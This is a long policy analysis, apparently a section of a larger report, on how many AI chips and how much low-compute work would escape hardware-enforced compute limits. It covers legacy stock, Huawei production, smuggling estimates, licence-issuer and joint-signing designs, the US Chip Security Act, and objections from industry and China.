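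## Which chips and which dangerous work would escape the limits?

Even a perfectly secure mechanism limits only the chips that contain it. That leaves out chips sold before it existed and chips from makers who never adopted it. Some dangerous work also needs so little computing that a limit aimed at large training runs would not affect it.

### How long the old chips matter

The 2024 estimate mentioned earlier is that secure mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a more recent forecasting essay, allows three to seven years to develop chips that can withstand attack by a state, then three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres. Counting from early 2026, the replacement would be complete between 2032 and 2037. Retrofitted hardware that only shows evidence of tampering could be widespread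 between 2029 and 2033. These dates assume plenty of money and willing chipmakers, neither of which is likely soon, according to the essay.

Chips sold before the mechanism is introduced, or legacy chips, will make up a shrinking share of total capacity as companies buy new ones. If total capacity grows by a factor of g each year, their share after t years is 1 ÷ gᵗ. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and total capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At 2.5-fold growth, the legacy share would be 16 per cent after two years and 3 per cent after four. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold, perhaps because developers ran short of electricity, it would be 44 per cent after two years and 20 per cent after four.

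Old chips stay just as fast as their share of the world's stock shrinks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures that stock in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the stock had passed 15 million by January 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to add about 23 million during the year, so 40 million is a reasonable round estimate for the end of 2026.

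The largest training run that Epoch AI had listed by mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. One per cent of the stock, or 400,000 H100-equivalents, could repeat that run in 36 days at 40 per cent efficiency.

Older chips without the limits would soon fall behind if the largest training runs kept growing. Those runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Four more years at that rate would bring them to about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, which would take 400,000 H100s some 60 years. But an agreement that capped training runs would stop that growth. A hidden project with older chips would then be competing against rivals who had stayed at the cap, so those chips matter most when the limits are working.

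Delay would increase the number of chips without limits. About 160 million H100-equivalents without limits would already exist if the first limited chips went on sale in mid-2028, and about 1.6 billion if they went on sale at the end of 2030, assuming 2.5-fold growth each year.

Few of these chips would wear out in the meantime. Epoch AI leaves retired chips in its totals because they probably make little difference. A mandate would also give owners a reason to keep old chips, since an unrestricted H100 would be worth more to anyone trying to avoid the limits.

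### What owners could retrofit

A firmware update is the quickest way to add a limit to a chip already in use, as in Petrie's 2024 licence design. A government could require cloud companies to install the update, but a smuggler would keep the old firmware.

Extra hardware could provide better protection. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, the start-up Tamper Sec is developing physical defences that fit existing servers, and another start-up, Earendil, is working on parts that destroy the hardware when somebody tampers with it. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month, but the essay found none still active when it was published. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from November 2024, estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then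 fit it to existing chips. No such product appears to be on sale.

Governments could instead pay to replace all the chips. At $30,000 each, 40 million H100s would cost $1.2 trillion. Newer chips offer more computing for the money, so the actual cost would be lower but still enormous. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the industry's total yearly investment at close to $1 trillion.

It would be much cheaper to monitor the old chips where they are, using the inspectors and cameras described earlier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are good candidates for this because they are large companies with known data centres. Together they held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If their share has not changed, everyone else has about 12 million H100-equivalents, and some of those owners are unknown.

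### Chips made in China

American rules that bind Nvidia and TSMC do not cover chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, unless Huawei builds in a mechanism, which it could do under a treaty.

Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Each is much slower than Nvidia's latest chips, so together they add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even the most powerful version, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100. The gap is probably wider in use, because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of each chip idle.

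The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 2026 chips use a slower type of memory. Most of the rest use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made in 2028, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Restricting memory is therefore a better way to control Chinese chips than any mechanism built into them.

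A small share of the world's AI compute can still train a large model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent efficiency, the centre could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in under four days and match Grok 4's training run in about six months. Huawei's entire 2026 output could match that run in just over two weeks if it were in one place.

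American sales policy could affect China's total computing power more than Huawei does, at least for a few years. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Any H200s sold without an enforcement mechanism would add to the existing chips that escape the limits. But strict limits could make Huawei's chips more attractive. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues, which found that overly strict export controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's own development.

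### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. First, it added up the chips reported missing or diverted in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists discover about a quarter of all smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. This estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, which could plausibly be anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by how many chips each probably sells, which gave 700,000.

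Earlier estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are similar to Epoch AI's, but the agreement is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. Trade records are more independent evidence. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company founded in 2023 that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them reached China.

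Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about the affair to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports his testimony that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. He said Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia see some of the boxes. He acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. But he defended Nvidia's earlier statements that it had found no evidence of diversion, saying he had believed that Megaspeed was not sending chips there. He also pointed to Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's location software, as a remedy.

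The inspectors at Megaspeed depended on the company to open the boxes. If each chip had been able to sign a reply, Nvidia could have sent a request to all 136,000 and listed those that did not answer. If the chips had also needed a licence to run, the missing ones would have stopped working when it ran out.

Smuggled chips without a mechanism are already part of the legacy stock, so counting them again would exaggerate the problem. But smuggling moves them towards owners who refuse inspections. The smuggled chips are also scattered. One Chinese dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 to 300 at a time, and the largest single order in that report was for 2,000.

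Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In his opening statement, Senator Tim Scott listed both remote access and smuggling as ways around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Built-in limits would still apply to rented chips that have them, but not to smuggled legacy chips.

### Work that needs little compute

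Limits on computing restrain AI development only as long as dangerous results take a lot of computing, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek's V3, released five months later, took 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many, and did at least as well on most standard tests.

The cost of running a model has fallen too. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance drops between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that drop comes from cheaper chips and competition, so it overstates the gain from algorithms. It is also weak evidence about training.

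A cautious assumption is that the compute needed to train a model to a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the largest that satellites may miss, would need almost four years to repeat Grok 4's training run today. After three years of these improvements, the same site could train an equally capable model in 54 days. Legacy chips make up a smaller share of the world's computing power every year, but under this assumption each one also becomes three times more useful for reaching any fixed level of danger.

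Other methods reuse computing that somebody else has already done. Fine-tuning an existing model, for example, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation, according to research by Pistillo and Villalobos that Ansari cites. For a model like DeepSeek V3, 1 per cent is 3.3 × 10²² operations, which a single pod of 256 H100s could perform in under four days. An owner can start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put such models about four months behind the best closed models. In cyber capabilities, the gap was six to seven months as of October.

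In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a company that trains a large "teacher" model above a legal threshold, never releases it, and uses it to make a product that falls below the threshold. Limits in the chips would work better than the law in this case, because they would block the teacher's training run. FlexHEG's records would also follow the teacher's answers to the smaller model if both ran on guarded chips. But answers collected over the internet from another company's model would arrive without a record, so the computing used to produce them would not count.

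A developer can also spend more computing on running a model instead of training it, for example by having it reason at length before answering, or make a thousand attempts at a problem and keep the best. Ansari cites Sara Hooker's argument that this can greatly change how risky a model is without adding to its training total. Bandwidth limits do not prevent this, because they are designed to leave room for running models. A usage licence does restrict it, because the licence counts all use of the chip, so the owner would have to choose between long reasoning and other work.

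Ansari also cites research by Puri suggesting that models well below the thresholds in current laws can pose significant safety risks. Counting operations would not distinguish dangerous work with such models from ordinary business or research.

### Can tighter limits keep up?

Defenders of compute limits reply that the most capable models still need the most computing. Better algorithms help large developers as well as small ones, and large developers are not using them to cut back on computing. According to Epoch AI, the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. New dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in very large projects, giving governments some time to prepare before smaller groups catch up.

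That is a good argument for limiting the largest runs, but the warning time may be short. Open-weight developers reached the level of the best closed models in about four months, and many of them had large clusters of their own. Limits that also slowed those developers would lengthen the warning time, but nobody has measured by how much. The computing needed to catch up is also widely available. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI computing probably does not belong to the leading developers. OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly 4 per cent of a stock of 40 million.

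Governments could also lower the limits as algorithms improve. Licences and flexHEG rules allow this, but a fixed pod's size is set at the factory. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²³ after three years to stay equally strict. That is less than the volunteer-run training of Covenant-72B used. After five years the limit would have to be about 4 × 10²², which a pod of 256 H100s could do in five days.

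At that level the limit would apply to many universities and ordinary companies. Ansari cites Puri's warning that lowering thresholds to catch small dangerous models would disrupt a lot of harmless work, and notes that laws tend to change more slowly than algorithms. Lower limits also would not remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Adding up the uncontrolled compute

The chips and licences that escape control can be put into one sum:

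uncontrolled compute = legacy chips + chips made outside the scheme + altered chips + unexpired licences.

In the most favourable case, every new chip outside China would have a working limit from the start of 2027. If the world's stock of compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 250 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. About 200 million would have limits, and 40 million would be older chips without them. If Huawei's output stayed between 1 and 4 per cent of Nvidia's, it would add 2 million to 8 million without limits.

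Nobody knows how many owners would alter their chips. The table assumes 1 per cent, about the level that inspectors checking 300 chips per owner would probably detect. It also assumes that licences last three days and that the issuer refuses every renewal at the same moment.

For China, the legacy figure is 10 per cent of the world's stock, based on the country's share of all computing since 2022 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This may be slightly high. The table also assumes that China buys three million chips with limits. Each entry is the number of operations possible in the following year at 40 per cent efficiency.

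| Source of uncontrolled compute | World | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy chips | 5 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Chips made outside the scheme | 2.5 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ |
| Altered chips | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Unexpired licences | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

Legacy chips make up 78 to 88 per cent of the world total. If governments brought the five big cloud and internet companies' old chips under control, the legacy figure would fall to about 1.5 × 10²⁹ but would still be the largest item. If licences lasted 30 days instead of three, the last row would rise tenfold, to two-fifths of the legacy figure.

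In China's case, Huawei's new chips would overtake the legacy stock as the largest item if Huawei's output exceeded about 2 per cent of Nvidia's. The security of the limited chips also matters more than the table suggests, because a government might try to unlock all three million of them instead of 1 per cent. If it succeeded, the altered chips would contribute almost 4 × 10²⁸ operations, nearly as many as the legacy chips.

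Even the lower total for China, about 7.6 × 10²⁸ operations a year, equals 150 training runs the size of Grok 4's. Most of those chips would be busy with ordinary work, but a secret project using 1 per cent of them could match Grok 4's run in about eight months. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2026, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about four weeks.

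## Who would hold the off switch, and would governments and chipmakers accept it?

The licence figures in the last table assume that the issuer refuses every renewal at the same time. That issuer could also stop the AI chips that a foreign country's banks and hospitals rely on, so buyers will care a great deal who the issuer is. It could be a single state or company, or a group of states that must sign jointly, though a limit fixed in the chip's circuits needs no issuer.

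### One issuer

An export authority such as the US Commerce Department could sign every licence itself, or order Nvidia to sign on its behalf. This is the simplest arrangement to run, and it suits export controls because the same officials already decide who may buy the chips.

Nobody can overrule a single issuer that refuses to sign. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and that the machines were useless when they reached Chechnya because somebody had locked them remotely. Most people would approve of that use of an off switch, but a government buying AI chips has to consider whether the issuer might use the same power in a trade dispute.

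If a single office issued all the licences, a new administration could also abolish it, and lawful chips would stop working as their licences ran out. The office could avoid this by signing very long licences, or a firmware update that removes the check, before it closed, but either step would end the limit for everyone.

A thief who copied the signing key could license any chip. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. A US government review board reported the following year that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Forged licences would be hard to spot, because an offline chip sends the issuer nothing when it accepts one.

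The thief could also use the key for sabotage. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip accepts a licence only if the licence has a higher serial number than the last one. A forged licence with the highest possible number would make the chip reject every genuine licence afterwards. The thief would first need a way to load the forged licence onto the chip, so a careful data centre would have some protection.

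### Joint signing

Several states could share control through an m-of-n scheme, in which n parties hold keys and a licence is valid only if at least m of them sign. The chip can store all n public keys and count the valid signatures. A flexHEG guarantee processor would check rule updates in the same way.

The parties can also split a single key. Suppose A, B and C want any two of them to be able to sign, and the key is the number 7. They draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. A gets the point (1, 10), B gets (2, 13) and C gets (3, 16). Lines through A's point can cross the axis at any height, so A alone learns nothing about the key. A and B together can see that the line rises by 3 at each step, and work back to 7.

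Real schemes do this with very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. The parties can also calculate a signature from their points without reassembling the secret. The chip then needs only one public key, which suits embedded off-switches because each block has little room. The parties can also give new points for the same secret to a different group, so membership can change after the factory has fixed the public key. However, former members could keep their old points, and nobody can prove that they have deleted them.

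If a licence needs signatures from m of n parties, anyone who steals m keys can forge one, and n − m + 1 parties can stop the chips by refusing to sign. Raising m therefore makes licences harder to forge but lets a smaller group stop the chips.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Stolen keys that forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
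| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 5 |

If it should take at least k parties to do either, then both m and n − m + 1 must be at least k, which is possible only if

n ≥ 2k − 1.

If a license needs two signatures (k = 2), there must be at least three signers, so the United States and China couldn't protect themselves from each other by sharing control on their own. If either could sign alone, each could license its own secret projects. If both had to sign, each could stop the other's chips, and the other would presumably retaliate. The side with more chips outside the scheme would then lose less.

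If two parties must both sign a licence, either can stop every chip by refusing. In theory, a third signer whom both trust would solve this. Adding more signers does not help if they vote in blocs. Suppose a licence needs signatures from five of seven governments, with four in one alliance and three in another. Neither alliance can reach five alone, so either can still stop every chip.

Withdrawals also make it easier for the remaining members to stop the chips. If one member leaves a 3-of-5 scheme, the other four can still issue licences, but two refusals are now enough to stop the chips. If a second leaves, all three remaining members have to sign, so any one of them can stop the chips. A treaty would need a procedure for replacing members before this happened.

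Aarne and Petrie describe a version for chips that run agreed rules. All approvers must consent to each new set of rules, which protects each of them from abuse by the others, although Aarne and Petrie also consider requiring only a supermajority. Each set of rules has a limited lifetime so that chips stay up to date, but the lifetime can be extended when the approvers disagree. A deadlock would leave the old rules in force instead of stopping the chips. This is much less dangerous for owners, but a state that likes the old rules can keep them by refusing every change.

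Joint signing makes key theft harder only if the keys are kept in systems that don't share the same weaknesses. If all five governments bought the same equipment to protect their keys, one flaw could expose all five.

### Rules with no issuer

With a fixed pod, there is no licence key to steal and nobody can refuse a renewal, so the buyer has less to fear from the seller. This holds only if the limit is built into the circuits. If it is in firmware, whoever signs the firmware can change the limit and effectively has the power of a licence issuer.

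If a state withdraws from an agreement that relies on fixed rules, its chips stay limited, but it can then openly put hundreds of technicians to work on breaking the limits. Its rivals cannot respond by withholding licences, and their own chips stay limited too.

Fixed rules also go out of date, and nobody can adjust them. Better algorithms can make a cap too generous. If the danger turns out to be smaller than governments feared, the cap will be too strict, and owners will have paid for computing they cannot use.

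### What the proposed agreements leave to people

None of the main proposals relies on chips alone. Aarne and Petrie distinguish between agreements in which chips supply evidence and those in which chips enforce agreed rules. Governments could add discretionary powers, such as withholding licences, to either kind.

Both kinds would need an international body to approve a common design, oversee production and decide which chips matter for AI. It would also keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, so that nobody could stockpile chips without guarantee processors. National intelligence agencies would look for violations and probably report them to this body, as they do with nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious groups could still get small amounts of unregistered computing, but they don't expect this to prevent control of the most powerful models. They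 expect registered chips to enforce simple rules without supervision, and rely on people to find unregistered ones.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes a "pause button" with three parts. The first is technical and includes caps on operations, offline licences, fixed sets and "model locking", which would restrict the use of finished models. The second is tracing chips, components and customers, and the third is regulation, such as export controls and production quotas. Al Ramiah and colleagues think the system is liable to collapse if any one part is missing.

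They compare the division of work to tax collection. A cap or licence resembles payroll tax, which an employer deducts before the worker is paid. Seizing illegal chips resembles collecting unpaid tax, and inspections resemble audits. Payroll tax needs no inspector when the deduction is made, but they warn that enforcement without verification "invites covert circumvention".

They also mention two thresholds that regulators often cite, a cluster capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second and a training total of 10²⁵ operations. They want an expert panel to revise these as algorithms improve, using tests of what models can do, which would require chips with adjustable limits. The training threshold is the stricter of the two. A cluster at the capacity threshold has about 100,000 H100s and, at 40 per cent efficiency, would reach 10²⁵ operations in under three days. A cap on cluster size would therefore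 allow training runs far above the training cap, so chips would also have to count operations.

Most of the pause button's mechanisms come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. That report gives unattended chips the smallest role, since it does not cover enforcement and often favors inspectors over new chip technology.

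### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the American bill closest to becoming law, would not set up any of these arrangements. It began in May 2025 as a proposal to require location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days, and its requirements then became steadily more flexible.

By July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) offered several ways to comply, including audits at the customer's site, certification by an American company that all the chips were accounted for, and location pings through a landmark server. Commerce could also accept other mechanisms. A version from August 2025, on the House Rules Committee (2025) website, allowed a year instead of 180 days and still required a mechanism "that permits location verification". In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a version that required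 a mechanism to reliably verify, with or without a location signal, whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip.

Representative Bill Huizenga offered a further version as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give Commerce 210 days to report to Congress, 270 to propose regulations and a year to finish them. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

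Suppose chip 4471 goes to a cloud company in Malaysia, Commerce has chosen audits for that country, and the auditors later cannot find the chip. It keeps running at full speed, wherever it is, throughout the response. The responsible company first gets a reasonable time to check what went wrong. If the regulations include a duty to report, the company then informs BIS, which can investigate and impose penalties under existing export law.

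Huizenga's amendment also weakened the duty to report, saying that the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, where the committee's March version had called for a rule "that includes" one.

An American cloud company might not need any new chip feature. It could attest that its chips are accounted for, provided the Commerce Department accepts that it keeps continuous and secure control of them. The law would then add only the attestation and a legal penalty for making a false one. This would be sensible for Microsoft's data centre in Ireland but would do nothing about a shell company in Malaysia.

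The amendment also says that it does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware. These clauses limit what Congress is ordering but do not expressly prohibit anything. Two years after the bill becomes law, Commerce would have to assess stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and could then require them. A future commerce secretary might argue that a usage licence fits that description, though the clause on kill switches would be a strong argument against it.

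By contrast, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version is too weak. The audits only have to be "periodic", so unless they are random or come at very short notice, an owner can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The stronger mechanisms might also not be compulsory until about four years after the bill passes, which would be the end of 2030 if it became law this month.

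The bill's best chance is to pass as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, senators planned to add it to their version along with two other bills (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

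*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass Defence Bill* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that leaders expected to release the defence package within days. The final text was not public as of 4 December, so its clauses on reporting and kill switches may differ from the June version. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the bill still offers a choice of methods. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Such a tag would show where a chip is but would not stop it from working.

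### Objections from industry and China

Nvidia objected to off switches most directly in an August 2025 blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, called "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Reber argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw, outside the owner's control, that hackers and hostile states would try to use. He rejected the comparison with smartphone features for finding or wiping a phone remotely, because those are optional software that the user controls.

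His main example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and that was designed to let officials recover the key to any conversation. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that the safeguard meant to guarantee this access relied on a 16-bit check. A user could try random values until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then use the encryption while shutting officials out. The government gave up on Clipper within a few years. The case shows that a back door can be unpopular and also fail against the people it is aimed at.

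Reber's argument is strongest against a switch that accepts a shutdown command at any time, because anyone who obtains the command key can stop every chip at once. With usage licences, an attacker could instead disrupt the issuer until the licences ran out, though licences that last several days would give the issuer time to recover. A location check that only reports gives an attacker no way to stop a chip, but the list of chip locations would be worth stealing. Nvidia also can't rely as easily on Reber's distinction between optional and compulsory features now that it requires some foreign cloud companies to run Fleet Intelligence.

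The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately disagreed. According to Newsroom America, he recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this".

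Foster supports the bill, and Nvidia neither put anything in writing nor responded to the magazine's request for comment. But his account fits what Nvidia did less than three weeks later, when it announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign cloud companies. The association's objection cannot apply to every option, because auditors have long counted equipment. It is stronger against location pings, since nobody has published a test of them on AI chips whose owner was trying to cheat.

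Supporters of the bill reply that the current system is already failing. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. It argues that BIS cannot keep up with diversion on that scale without location checks. The smuggling is a good reason to want better reporting, but it does not answer Reber, whose main complaint was about off switches. The two sides often argue about different things, because the bill's supporters aren't asking for off switches, which Nvidia rejects most loudly.

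The difference has not reassured Chinese officials. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August, news organisations reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

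Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 had a hidden switch, and Beijing has its own reason to steer customers towards Huawei. Still, the proposals alone gave the regulator an argument, a year before either house of Congress was ready to vote on them. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese government also condemned the plan to put the three chip bills in the defence package.

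These objections are mostly to American control, so China might accept a mechanism that it helped design and whose licences it had to co-sign, but it would be unlikely to accept the same mechanism under sole American control. In a 2024 essay, *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, the compute-governance researcher Lennart Heim argued that advocates should start from a specific threat and show how a chip feature would reduce it. He also warned that new features take years to reach most of the chips in use. By his test, a location report is a reasonable answer to smuggling, and joint licences might suit a treaty between rivals. A switch that only Washington controls is useful mainly against the buyers who have the least reason to buy a chip that contains one.

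### Surveillance, coercion and concentrated power

Even a system that only reports can give its operator a great deal of power. Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce record the location and current user of every exported AI chip, and require sellers and others to supply the information. Rehman wants this record-keeping to be compulsory because the records could later help inspectors verify a treaty. For an importing country, the record is an inventory of its computing power held by a foreign government. The amendment directs Commerce to be flexible about countries with data-protection laws, but does not direct it to apply any of the requirements to chips inside the United States.

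Usage licences would also give the issuer the power to coerce buyers. If licences last three days, an issuer could shut down most of an ally's AI services within the week, and might win a negotiation just by threatening to. The ally could ask for a reserve of, say, 30 days of licences, but a dishonest buyer with a big fleet could use the same reserve to finish a large training run. Any licence length that gives the buyer security also takes some control away from the issuer.

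A permanent baseline, like the one proposed for flexHEG, is a partial solution. If every chip could always run in a small pod without a licence, an issuer could block large training runs but could not switch off a hospital's software. The issuer would give up the ability to shut down all computing, including dangerous uses of existing models. A government worried mainly about training might accept that, but one worried about cyberattacks carried out with existing models probably would not.

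A government that licensed every large cluster could also abuse that power at home, by favouring companies that supported it or refusing to renew a critic's licence on the pretext of security. Requiring several signatures helps only if the signers are independent of one another. Three ministries that answer to the same president are effectively one issuer, whereas a court or a foreign government might refuse to sign.

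Secrecy would make abuse easier, but public logs might help, as they do on the web. Major browsers now accept a website's security certificate only with evidence that the issuer has entered it in public logs, which lets website owners look for forgeries. A chip could require a signed receipt showing that its licence was in a log. Stolen keys would be harder to use undetected, and owners could show that an issuer had treated them differently from their competitors. But the log would also show how many chips each owner was running, information that companies and armed forces would want to hide. Replacing owners' names with code numbers would help a little, although anyone who knew roughly how many chips a company had could probably work out which entries belonged to it.
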